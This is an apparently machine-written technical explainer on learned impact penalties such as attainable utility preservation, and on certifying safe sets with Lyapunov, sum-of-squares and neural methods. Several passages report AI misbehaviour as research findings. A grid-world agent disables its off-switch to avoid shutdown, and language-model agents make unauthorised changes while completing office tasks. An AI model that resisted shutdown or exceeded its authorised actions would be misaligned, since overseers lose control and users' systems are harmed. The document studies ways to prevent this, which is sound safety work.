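# Keeping an agent in a certified safe set while its impact penalty is still being learned

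## Background: learned impact penalties and certified safe sets

Reinforcement learning trains an *agent*, which is a machine or the program that runs it, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. It can do damage while it learns, and afterwards too if its designers left something out of the score. One remedy is an *impact penalty*, which takes points away from actions in proportion to how much they change what the agent could still achieve. Another is a *certified safe set*, a region of harmless situations together with a proof that the agent will not leave it. The agent computes the impact penalty from estimates that it must itself learn, so the penalty is least reliable at the start of training, when the agent is also least skilled.

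### States, actions and Q-values

A robot carries parts across a factory floor, past an expensive press. Its *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its speed and whether the press still works. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as speeding up, turning or doing nothing (the *no-op*). The *dynamics* are the rule, which may be random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number set by its designers, such as 1 for delivering a part and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

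Reward that arrives later counts for less. A *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, multiplies it once for every step of waiting, so with γ = 0.996 a delivery a hundred steps away is worth about 0.67 now. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) puts all this into one number: the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and does as well as it can from then on. A robot that knew its Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It doesn't know them, so it starts with guesses and corrects them as it goes. After taking action a in state s and landing in state s′, a robot that uses the standard method, Q-learning, makes the update

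Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old guess and a better-informed one (the reward just received plus the guess about the rest), and the step size α sets how much of that gap to close. In the simplest version, which keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, a pair that the robot has never tried keeps the number it started with. That small fact causes most of the trouble later on.

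### A penalty on side effects

The reward in this example counts deliveries and leaves out the press, so a well-trained robot will clip the press if that makes its route quickest. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a similar factory robot to show why the omission is serious. The designers can correct the reward once they see the mistake, but by then the equipment is broken.

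Present-day software agents have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this pattern "harmful success" and notes that a finished task may reassure users so much that they miss the damage.

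The obvious repair is to list every harm and attach a fine to it, and the obvious objection is that nobody can finish the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general measure of disruption instead. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state with a baseline state, the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing on its last step. For every state in the world it asks how much harder that state has become to reach, and it averages the losses:

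d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(baseline; s) − reach(current; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all |S| states s, and reach(x; s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one, which is not true under cruder measures based only on whether the agent can get back to where it was.

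Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designers supply a set of side goals, each with its own reward function R_i, and the agent learns a Q-value Q_i for each. These Q_i are the *auxiliary value estimates*: how well the agent could pursue side goal i after a given action. The penalty adds up how far an action moves them, up or down, relative to doing nothing:

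PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

Since the units of a reward are arbitrary, AUP divides by a scale. One choice, which works when the side rewards are positive, is the total the agent could achieve after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

The agent then trains on the penalised reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

in which λ, zero or larger, sets how cautious it should be.

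In an invented example, the factory robot has two side goals, stamping widgets with the press and keeping the floor clean, worth 8 and 4 to it after a no-op. Clipping the press would cut these values to 0 and 2. The penalty is 8 + 2 = 10 and the scale is 8 + 4 = 12, so with λ = 0.67 (the default in the AUP experiments) the collision reduces the robot's reward by 0.56. Discounting over a ten-step detour reduces it by about 0.04, so the robot takes the detour, provided the moves along it carry little penalty of their own.

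The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids its own shutdown is more able to pursue almost any goal than it would be if switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The formula compares each action with a no-op at that step because other baselines can reward the wrong behavior. In a toy sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state takes the dish off the conveyor belt before the customer can eat it. An agent compared with a world in which it had never acted rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to break as it would have without the agent.

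Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, with side goals drawn at random. A version that plans ahead with a perfect model of the world avoided the bad outcome in all five. A version without a model avoided it in four, but failed in the world where the agent should leave its off-switch alone, because shutdown comes two steps later and a one-step comparison with the no-op barely detects it. As few as five random side goals were enough to produce careful behaviour in the world where the agent must not push a crate into a corner. These results are encouraging, though the worlds are tiny. The agents' behaviour is also sensitive to λ. When λ was above 1, they stopped finishing the task in worlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, since ending the episode makes every side goal unattainable.

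As Overman and Bayati (2026) observe in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the original AUP method has no formal guarantee on how often the agent will do something undesirable. There is a proof that the penalty converges in the limit of endless exploration, but it doesn't cover the agent's behavior at any particular time before then.

### Sets that a system cannot leave

Control engineers take the unsafe states as given and look for a region from which the system never reaches them. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition that a set of states is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish this property from the weaker one of *controlled invariance*,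 which requires only that some controller could keep the system inside the set. A robot's current policy can therefore still take it out of a controlled invariant set.

The set of states in which the robot is not touching the press is not forward invariant. Suppose the robot is one metre from the press and rolling towards it at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second each second. It needs v²/2b = 4/2 = 2 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate, so it can no longer avoid a collision. A better set contains only the states in which the distance to the press is at least v²/2b. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a robot that starts in this set and brakes fully whenever it reaches the edge never leaves it. Away from the edge, it can take any action.

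That short argument is a simple certificate. In general, a *certified safe set* is a forward invariant set that contains no unsafe states, together with a proof with explicit assumptions and an explicit probability of failure. For systems more complex than a trolley with brakes, the proof usually uses either a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory near a rest point, or a barrier function, whose zero level the system cannot cross.

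The assumptions deserve as much attention as the proof. If oil on the floor cuts a robot's braking rate to half the assumed value, the safe set is wrong and the theorem, though still correct, does not apply to that robot. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge of the dynamics. The learner must therefore start with a rough model with an error bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics the bound allows.

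AUP measures impact against a no-op, which need not be a safe action. In the braking example, the no-op lets the rolling robot coast into the press, yet its penalty is zero by construction, no matter how well the agent has learned its estimates. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their own measure. For a car on a winding road, the default outcome of doing nothing is a crash, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

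### How strong the guarantee is

"Will not leave" covers promises of very different strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort them with a constraint function c that is positive whenever something is wrong. The strongest promise holds *for every trajectory*:

c(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ 0 at every step k

where x is the state, u the action and w whatever disturbance the world throws in. The braking argument is of this kind, so long as its assumptions hold.

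Anything learned from noisy data will normally offer less, a promise *with high probability*, and then it matters what the probability covers. The version in Brunke and colleagues bounds the chance of a violation at each step. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound it over the whole episode of T steps, with C as the safe set:

P( s_t is in C for all t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

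An agent can be very likely to stay safe at each step but unlikely to stay safe over a whole run. If failures are independent, a robot that is safe at each step with probability 0.999 has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a failure.

The weakest guarantee is that the expected total safety cost of an episode stays below a budget d. Much of the work on constrained reinforcement learning uses this form. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of how it can hide bad episodes: with a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 0 in ninety episodes and 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, so it passes. They also ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also failed the average test,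 so they don't show the pattern the title describes. The clear example is constrained policy optimisation, whose cost averaged 19 overall, within budget, and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

A limit on expected cost can also limit the chance of any unsafe step, but only if the budget is very small. If the cost counts unsafe steps and its expected total is below δ, then the chance of even one unsafe step is also below δ. A budget of 25 gives no such bound, and Mestres and colleagues stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. Some published guarantees combine a high-probability statement with a limit on an average. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the *expected* cost of each episode stays within budget throughout learning. Overman and Bayati's proposed successor to AUP also guarantees an average, adjusting λ after each observed loss so that the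 long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a chosen target.

### What the agent prefers and where it can go

A penalty shapes what the agent prefers, while a certificate limits where it can go. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three ways to make a heating controller meet a service requirement: give violations a fixed weight in the reward, raise that weight whenever the average violation exceeds a threshold, or use a model to replace each proposed action with one predicted to meet the requirement. Only the third method changes the action directly, since the first two rely on the controller learning to choose better actions.

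A fixed penalty weight may never give the best solution that satisfies a constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show this in *Position* with a problem small enough to check by hand. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for any weight c below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 for any c above 1, which is stricter than the limit requires. No weight gives the right answer. *Position* accepts penalties for soft preferences but not for non-negotiable requirements, and "do not break the press" is surely one of those requirements.

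According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent under a soft constraint can explore all states and actions regardless of safety. It learns that breaking the press incurs a large penalty after breaking it or doing something similar.

A certificate can't replace the impact penalty, because it only excludes states that somebody thought to call unsafe. A proof about the press does not protect the vase on the windowsill, and the purpose of an impact penalty is to cover unlisted things like that vase. A blanket rule against irreversible change would be too restrictive a substitute. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would stop an agent from ever making an omelette, whatever the reward, since that means breaking eggs.

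A natural approach is to use both. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends roughly this, with soft penalties during training and hard filters on the agent's actions once it is deployed. This suits an agent that trains in a simulator, where a broken press does no real damage. A robot that learns on the real factory floor needs the hard filters from the first day. Turner and colleagues thought AUP should be compatible with methods for safe training, but they were concerned with the agent's final policy and did not test the combination. It therefore remains open whether a certificate can protect the factory while the penalty is still wrong.

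## How wrong the penalty is while its estimates are being learned

An AUP agent learns its penalty and its behaviour from the same experience. It keeps a table of Q-values for each of its N side goals and another table, Q_AUP, for the penalised reward R_AUP. It chooses its actions from Q_AUP. After every move it updates all the tables by Q-learning, using the same learning rate α but each table's own reward.

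The side rewards R_1 to R_N never change, but the agent has to compute R_AUP from the current values in its side-goal tables. The reward used to train its final table therefore changes as those tables are updated.

The penalty for an action depends on the difference between two entries, Q_i(s, a) and Q_i(s, no-op), and a single move updates only one of them. If the factory robot has clipped the press a hundred times but has never stood still in front of it, the first entry has been learned from experience while the second is still an initial guess. Q_AUP(s, a) also continues to reflect old penalties after the side-goal estimates improve, until the robot next takes action a in state s.

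### What the convergence theorem promises

Turner and colleagues prove that this process settles down eventually. With probability 1, Q_AUP(s, a) converges for every state and action, under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state without end, while its choices become greedy in the limit.
- The learning rates α shrink over time, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes random noise die away.
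- SCALE stays positive and converges.

The proof first shows that the side goals' Q-values converge, by the classic theorem on Q-learning. PENALTY therefore converges, and so does R_AUP. Once R_AUP has almost stopped changing, Q-learning on it converges as well.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved the classic Q-learning convergence theorem for finite environments and an agent that follows a fixed policy, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The finiteness condition matters. In the simulations of *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025), a Q-learner balancing load in a system with infinitely many states seemed to diverge, and decreasing the learning rate made no visible difference.

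The theorem would still hold even if the robot broke ten thousand presses before its estimates settled. The theorem's conditions also require the robot to keep trying the moves that break the press, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the press safe.

The conditions also don't distinguish fast learning from extremely slow learning. Learning rates of 1/t and 1/t^0.8 both satisfy them, where t counts the updates. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that the time needed grows polynomially in 1/(1 − γ) with rates like 1/t^0.8, but exponentially with 1/t, and gives a simple example where the exponential delay occurs. The bound for 1/t contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), where γ is the discount. At the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, this factor is 2^250, or more than 10^75.

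Better learning rates help enormously but still leave a heavy bill. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, found that the number of samples Q-learning needs to get every value within ε of the truth is, in the worst case, of the order

|S| |A| / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

for |S| states and |A| actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.996 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is about 4 billion. That figure is for hard cases with random outcomes, and a small, predictable grid world is far easier.

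### From errors in the values to errors in the penalty

Suppose every side-goal estimate is within e of its limit. Each term of the penalty is a difference between two estimates, so it can be wrong by at most 2e. Adding up N such terms gives

| PENALTY(s, a) − PENALTY*(s, a) | ≤ 2Ne

where the star marks the value in the limit.

If the side rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, a Q-value can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 250, and a starting guess can be wrong by that much. In ideal training, the agent knows the dynamics exactly and updates every entry once per round, which multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Reducing that error from 250 to 2.5 takes about 1,150 rounds, since 0.996¹¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01. With 30 side goals, the penalty may still be off by 2 × 30 × 2.5 = 150.

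How much an error of 150 matters depends on the damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) shows that if the agent can be sure of getting from either of two states to the other within k steps, the two states' values for any such side goal differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). That is 1 for a single step and about 10 for ten steps. So a move that the robot can undo in one step has a true penalty of at most 30 across all 30 goals, and an error of 150 could hide it. Wrecking the whole factory might carry a penalty in the thousands, far above the error. Breaking a press that matters to only one side goal carries a penalty of at most 250, which is not comfortably above the error. A half-learned penalty is therefore likely to detect widespread damage before it detects damage to one particular thing.

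Small errors in R_AUP can also accumulate in Q_AUP, which the agent uses to choose its actions. If R_AUP is wrong by δ at every step, Q_AUP can be wrong by as much as δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996, an error of 0.01 per step could shift Q_AUP by as much as 2.5, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task in most of the grid worlds.

The 2Ne bound is pessimistic in one respect, because an error that affects both entries equally cancels out. At the start of training, however, that same cancellation removes the penalty altogether. If every entry in a side-goal table starts at the same number, then Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op) is zero for every action in every state. The agent begins with no restraint at all. (If the common number is zero, SCALE is zero too, and the program needs a special rule to avoid dividing by it.)

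The robot also learns little from its first accident. Suppose one side goal is stamping widgets, and its table starts at zero. When the robot clips the press, it gets no stamping reward and lands in a state whose entries are also zero, so the update changes nothing. The collision will carry no penalty for this goal until the robot has stamped some widgets and updates have propagated the value of stamping back, state by state, to the no-op entry beside the press.

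Starting the table at 250 causes the opposite problem, because the states with a broken press also start with an estimated value of 250. Even with α = 1, each update in those states lowers the estimate by only 0.4%, so the robot must spend a long time in a factory with a broken press before it learns that it has lost anything.

### Training in the grid worlds

In the 2019 and 2020 experiments, nothing restrained the agent during this period. In the grid worlds, Turner and colleagues drew 30 side rewards at random, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent then moved at random for 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. It computed penalties and stored them in its tables, but they did not affect its actions. For the next 2,000 episodes, it took a random action with probability 0.2, or about four times in a full-length episode, and otherwise took the action with the highest Q_AUP.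 The reported results come from the greedy policy after training.

The successes in those worlds were measured after training, so they don't reflect the crates the agent pushed into corners during as many as 80,000 random moves. This was a reasonable way to test whether the finished penalty gives the right incentives, since each new episode in the simulation brings a new crate.

The learning rate was a constant 1, which breaks the theorem's condition on learning rates. This does little harm here because the dynamics are deterministic, so one try shows everything a move can do, with no noise to average out. It would matter if the dynamics were random. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) shows that under a constant rate, the error bound stops falling at a level that depends on the rate.

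The estimates may still have been inaccurate at the end of training. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an essay on these experiments, puts the off-switch world at about 19 states. With five actions, that makes 95 entries per table, so 80,000 random moves would update each entry about 840 times on average. The true figure was probably much lower because many episodes there ended early, and even 840 falls short of the 1,150 ideal rounds. Yet the version of AUP that plans ahead used these same learned values and avoided the side effect, probably because the penalty needs only the differences between values to be roughly right, and they can be while the values themselves are still far off.

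Turner and colleagues found that a discount of about 0.996 gave the best results in the crate world. With much lower values, the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving around, and with values closer to 1, the side-goal estimates took too long to learn.

### Training in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. It ought to leave the green patterns alone, but the reward doesn't mention them. With billions of states, a table is out of the question, so Turner and colleagues used neural networks and trained in stages:

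| Training steps | What the agent was learning | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | Moved at random, to collect images for a network that compresses each image to one number | None |
| Next 1 million | Q-values for a single side goal, with that number as its reward | None |
| Last 3.9 million | The task itself, with the side-goal network now fixed | On, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1 |

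Under this schedule, the penalty's estimates no longer change while the agent learns from them, but any errors the network has after a million steps remain. The agent also faced no penalty for the first 22% of training. The penalty then started at a hundredth of its final weight, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to stand still.

Turner and colleagues compared trained AUP agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been with no agent present. On the four tasks, the AUP agents' side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% and roughly 75% of the unpenalised agents'. The AUP agents earned more task reward on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

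Poor estimates may also lead to more damage. When the first network compressed each image to several numbers instead of one, the side goals became harder to learn and side effects generally increased. Turner and colleagues presume that badly learned Q-values explain the increase, though they did not isolate the cause.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers a closer comparison. It tests a method related to AUP that rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later, and the agent learns this reward as it explores. With exact values, the trained agent caused no side effects in a world with a vase or in one with a box. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent averaged 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 0.22 in the box world over the last 1,000 of 50,000 episodes, when it had stopped exploring.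 The two versions also used different discounts, so the network may not account for the whole gap. An agent without the extra reward caused one side effect in every episode, so even the rough estimates prevented most side effects.

### Delayed effects

Some of the penalty's mistakes have nothing to do with learning. In the off-switch world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Turner and colleagues analyse this with a single side goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch immediately has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. The no-op has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249, even though continuing to do nothing leads to shutdown. This is because a Q-value measures the return from taking an action and then playing optimally for the side goal, and after one no-op the agent can still disable the switch on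 its second step.

The penalty for disabling the switch is 1, when it should be about 250. Dividing this penalty by SCALE and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a loss of 0.0027 for an action that lets the agent go on to collect a reward of 1. These are the exact values, so further training would not change the agent's choice.

The planning version of AUP fixes this by looking further ahead. It compares "disable, then do nothing until step nine" with "do nothing until step nine", rather than comparing the action with a single no-op. In the second case the agent has shut down by step nine, so the penalty is large. But this comparison requires a model that can predict those nine steps. If the agent also had to learn the dynamics, the model's errors would add to those in its value estimates.

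Even with a perfect model, the penalty can give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must leave the house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks ahead is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it plans to close it. Once it is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase anyway, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. They recommend comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened had it done nothing since the start of the episode, which does give it a reason to close the door. But this is the same baseline that leads an agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

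## Computing a region of attraction when the dynamics are known

A certificate that protects the press from the first training step onward can't rely on anything the agent has yet to learn. The easiest case is when the engineers know the dynamics exactly and already have a simple controller that works near some resting state, such as a robot standing still at its charging point. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which that controller brings the system back to rest. Engineers who know this region can let the agent experiment inside it, with the controller ready to take over. They can rarely find the exact region, so they look for a smaller set that provably lies inside it.

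Most of the methods use continuous-time dynamics x′ = f(x), where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, and f describes the machine with the trusted controller switched on. The rest point is at x = 0. A certificate for f covers only the trusted controller's behavior, so the agent's own experiments need a separate check at every step.

### Lyapunov's conditions

More than a century ago, Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove that a system returns to rest without calculating a single trajectory. It requires a function V, now called a *Lyapunov function*, that behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction:

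- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x other than 0

Here ∇V is the slope of V, so V′(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system passes through x.

These conditions usually hold only near the rest point. Engineers therefore take a *level set*, which contains every state with V(x) ≤ c, and choose c so that the set is bounded and V′ is negative everywhere in it except at 0. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) gives the standard proof that such a set is forward invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. A system that starts in the set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c and it never rises inside the set. V keeps falling and can stop falling only at the rest point, so the system converges there. If the set also contains no unsafe states, it is a certified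 safe set.

The one-dimensional system x′ = −x + x³ is small enough to check by hand. It has rest points at −1, 0 and 1. With V = x²,

V′ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. Every level c below 1 passes the test, and together these levels certify all states with |x| < 1. This is the exact region of attraction, because the system stays put at x = 1 and runs off to infinity from anywhere beyond it. If states with |x| ≥ 0.8 were unsafe, the engineers would pick a c below 0.64.

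Even in two dimensions, the choice of V can limit how much of the true region is certified. Take two independent copies of the same system, x′ = −x + x³ and y′ = −y + y³. The true region is the square with |x| < 1 and |y| < 1. The level sets of V = x² + y² are discs, and the largest usable one has radius 1 because a larger disc would contain the rest point at (1, 0). It covers 79% of the square and misses the corners. Using x⁴ + y⁴ instead raises the share to 93%, and x⁶ + y⁶ raises it to 96%.

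This example also shows why V must fall across an entire level set. At the point (1.05, 0.6), x² + y² is falling, because y² shrinks faster than x² grows. But x is already above 1 and will never fall back below 1.

### Sum-of-squares programming

The traditional way to find a first V is to linearize the dynamics. Near the rest point, f(x) is close to Ax for some matrix A. If that linear system is stable, solving AᵀP + PA = −I for P gives a quadratic V = xᵀPx that certifies some region, though possibly a tiny one. Certifying a larger region usually requires a more flexible V and a way to prove that V′ is negative at infinitely many points.

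When f is a polynomial, the standard method is *sum-of-squares programming*. Packard, Topcu and colleagues (2009), in *Quantitative Local Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, explain it for engineers who certify flight controls. They let V be a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown, so that V′ is a polynomial too. The task is then to show that certain polynomials are never negative. That is NP-hard in general for polynomials of degree four or more, so they ask for something stronger and easier to check, which is that the polynomial be a sum of squares. For example,

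2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² + xy − 3y²)² + ½(3xy + y²)²

and nobody who has seen the right-hand side can doubt that the left-hand side is never negative.

To find such a decomposition, a computer writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists the products x², xy and y² and Q is a symmetric matrix. Many matrices give the same polynomial, and the polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of them has no negative eigenvalues. Searching for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which good solvers exist.

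V only has to fall inside the level set, and demanding that it fall everywhere would rule out any system with a second rest point. A *multiplier* s, itself a sum of squares, relaxes the condition outside the set. The computer looks for an s such that

−V′ − l − s · (c − V) is a sum of squares

where l is a tiny positive function such as 10⁻⁶|x|². Inside the level set, c − V and s are both at least zero, so −V′ must be at least l, and V falls. Outside it, c − V is negative and the condition no longer forces V to fall. In the one-dimensional example, with V = x² and s = 2x²,

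−V′ − s · (c − V) = 2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(c − x²) = 2(1 − c)x²

For c = 0.99 this equals 0.02x², which leaves plenty of room for l, and the proof is complete.

The problem is non-convex because the condition multiplies V and s, which are both unknown. The usual approach is to alternate between two steps. The first step fixes V and finds multipliers and the largest c that works, then the largest ball (or other simple shape) that fits inside the level set. The second step fixes c, the ball and the multipliers, and looks for a new V that satisfies the conditions with some margin, which often allows c to grow in the next round. Packard and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees progress at each round, and the search can stop well short of the best answer.

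Their test case is the reversed Van der Pol oscillator:

x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂

The ordinary oscillator settles into a cycle. When time is reversed, it moves away from that cycle, which becomes the boundary of the region of attraction around the origin. The V from the linear approximation certifies a set containing a disc of radius 1.13. Alternating over quadratic functions increases the radius to 1.24, and thirty rounds with a degree-six V increase it to 1.52. In a later comparison in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a degree-six function covered 94% of the oscillator's true region.

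### Simulations and outer bounds

The result of the alternation depends on the initial V. Topcu, Packard and Seiler, in *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming* (2008), find a better initial V by simulating the system from many starting points. A suitable V must be at most 1 and falling along every trajectory that returns to rest, and above 1 along every trajectory that diverges. V is linear in its unknown coefficients, so each simulated point gives a linear inequality on them. A random walk through the coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities produces candidates for V. Each candidate then goes through the sum-of-squares test, which is easier with V fixed. The simulations play no part in the proof, so a misleading batch only wastes computing time.

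Diverging trajectories also limit how large a certified region can be, because no correct certificate can include them. Packard and colleagues studied an aircraft's pitching motion with four state variables. Using a quadratic V, they certified every starting state for which the sum of the squared variables was at most 9.2, and a V of degree four raised that limit to 15.8. One simulated trajectory that started at 17.0 diverged. The radius of the certified ball around the rest point is therefore within 4% of the largest possible, and further work on V could increase it very little.

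*Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems* (Henrion and Korda, 2012) computes *outer approximations*, sets that certainly contain the whole region of attraction. It defines the region more broadly, as every state from which some permitted controller could reach the target. The method describes trajectories by how long they spend in each part of the state space, rather than following them one at a time. This turns a nonlinear control problem into a linear one with infinitely many unknowns. Polynomials of increasing degree then give a series of finite problems, each a single semidefinite program that needs no alternation or initial guess. The excess in the approximation shrinks towards zero as the degree rises.

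An agent can't treat an outer approximation as safe, because it may include states from which the agent can't recover. Engineers can still use it to rule out states, since no controller can rescue the agent from a state outside it. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) suggests collision avoidance as a practical use. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, compute inner and outer approximations along with a polynomial controller, so the gap between the two approximations shows how much might be left to gain.

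### Neural networks and counterexamples

Many machines don't have polynomial dynamics, because parts that swing or rotate introduce sines and cosines. Replacing these with polynomials can leave much of the true region uncovered. For a model of two connected power generators, Liu and colleagues found that a degree-six sum-of-squares function covered only 18.5% of the true region, and that raising the degree didn't seem to help.

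A neural network can take almost any shape, so it is a natural candidate for V. Training it on sampled states, however, shows only that the conditions hold at those samples. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, introduced the loop that most later work follows:

1. A *learner* adjusts the network for V, and the controller with it, to reduce violations of Lyapunov's conditions on a set of sampled states.
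2. A *falsifier* searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the training set and the learner starts again. If it proves that none exists, the loop ends with a certificate.

According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the regions certified this way were in some cases 600% larger than those guaranteed for LQR, a standard linear controller.

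The proof comes entirely from the falsifier. Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. It either proves that no violation exists or returns a state where the condition fails or comes within a small tolerance of failing. It can therefore report false violations but should not certify an invalid V. False violations are common near the rest point, where V and V′ are both close to zero. To avoid them, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos separately prove, with explicit bounds, that V decreases within a small ball around the rest point. Liu and colleagues use a quadratic V there.

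*Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers for systems with varying parameters, ends its first stage before it has a proof. It moves on to enlarging the region once fewer than 1% of the tested states are counterexamples and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. That is a sensible time to move on, but a V that fails at 1% of states is not yet a certificate.

### Zubov's equation

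Lyapunov's conditions are inequalities, and a great many functions satisfy them, most with level sets much smaller than the true region. V. I. Zubov replaced the inequality with an equation. He looked for a function W that is 0 at the rest point, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the region's boundary and satisfies

W′(x) = −Ψ(x) · (1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive everywhere except at the rest point. Under mild technical conditions, the region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1.

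One way to construct W is to add up |x|² over the whole trajectory that starts at x, then map the total from the range zero to infinity into the range 0 to 1. For a stable enough rest point, the total is finite if the system settles there and infinite if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues work this out for x′ = −x + x³, where the total is −½ ln(1 − x²) and one choice of mapping gives W = x². This is the V used above, which explains why it certified the whole region.

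For harder systems they train a small neural network to satisfy the equation at 300,000 random points, then use dReal to find the highest level at which the proof succeeds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a controller together with the network. They draw training states both from inside the current estimate and from places where W is close to 1, because random sampling would mostly miss the region. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region filled less than 1% of the training box. They then train on counterexamples. They also replace dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks, which bounds V′ over boxes of states and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive.

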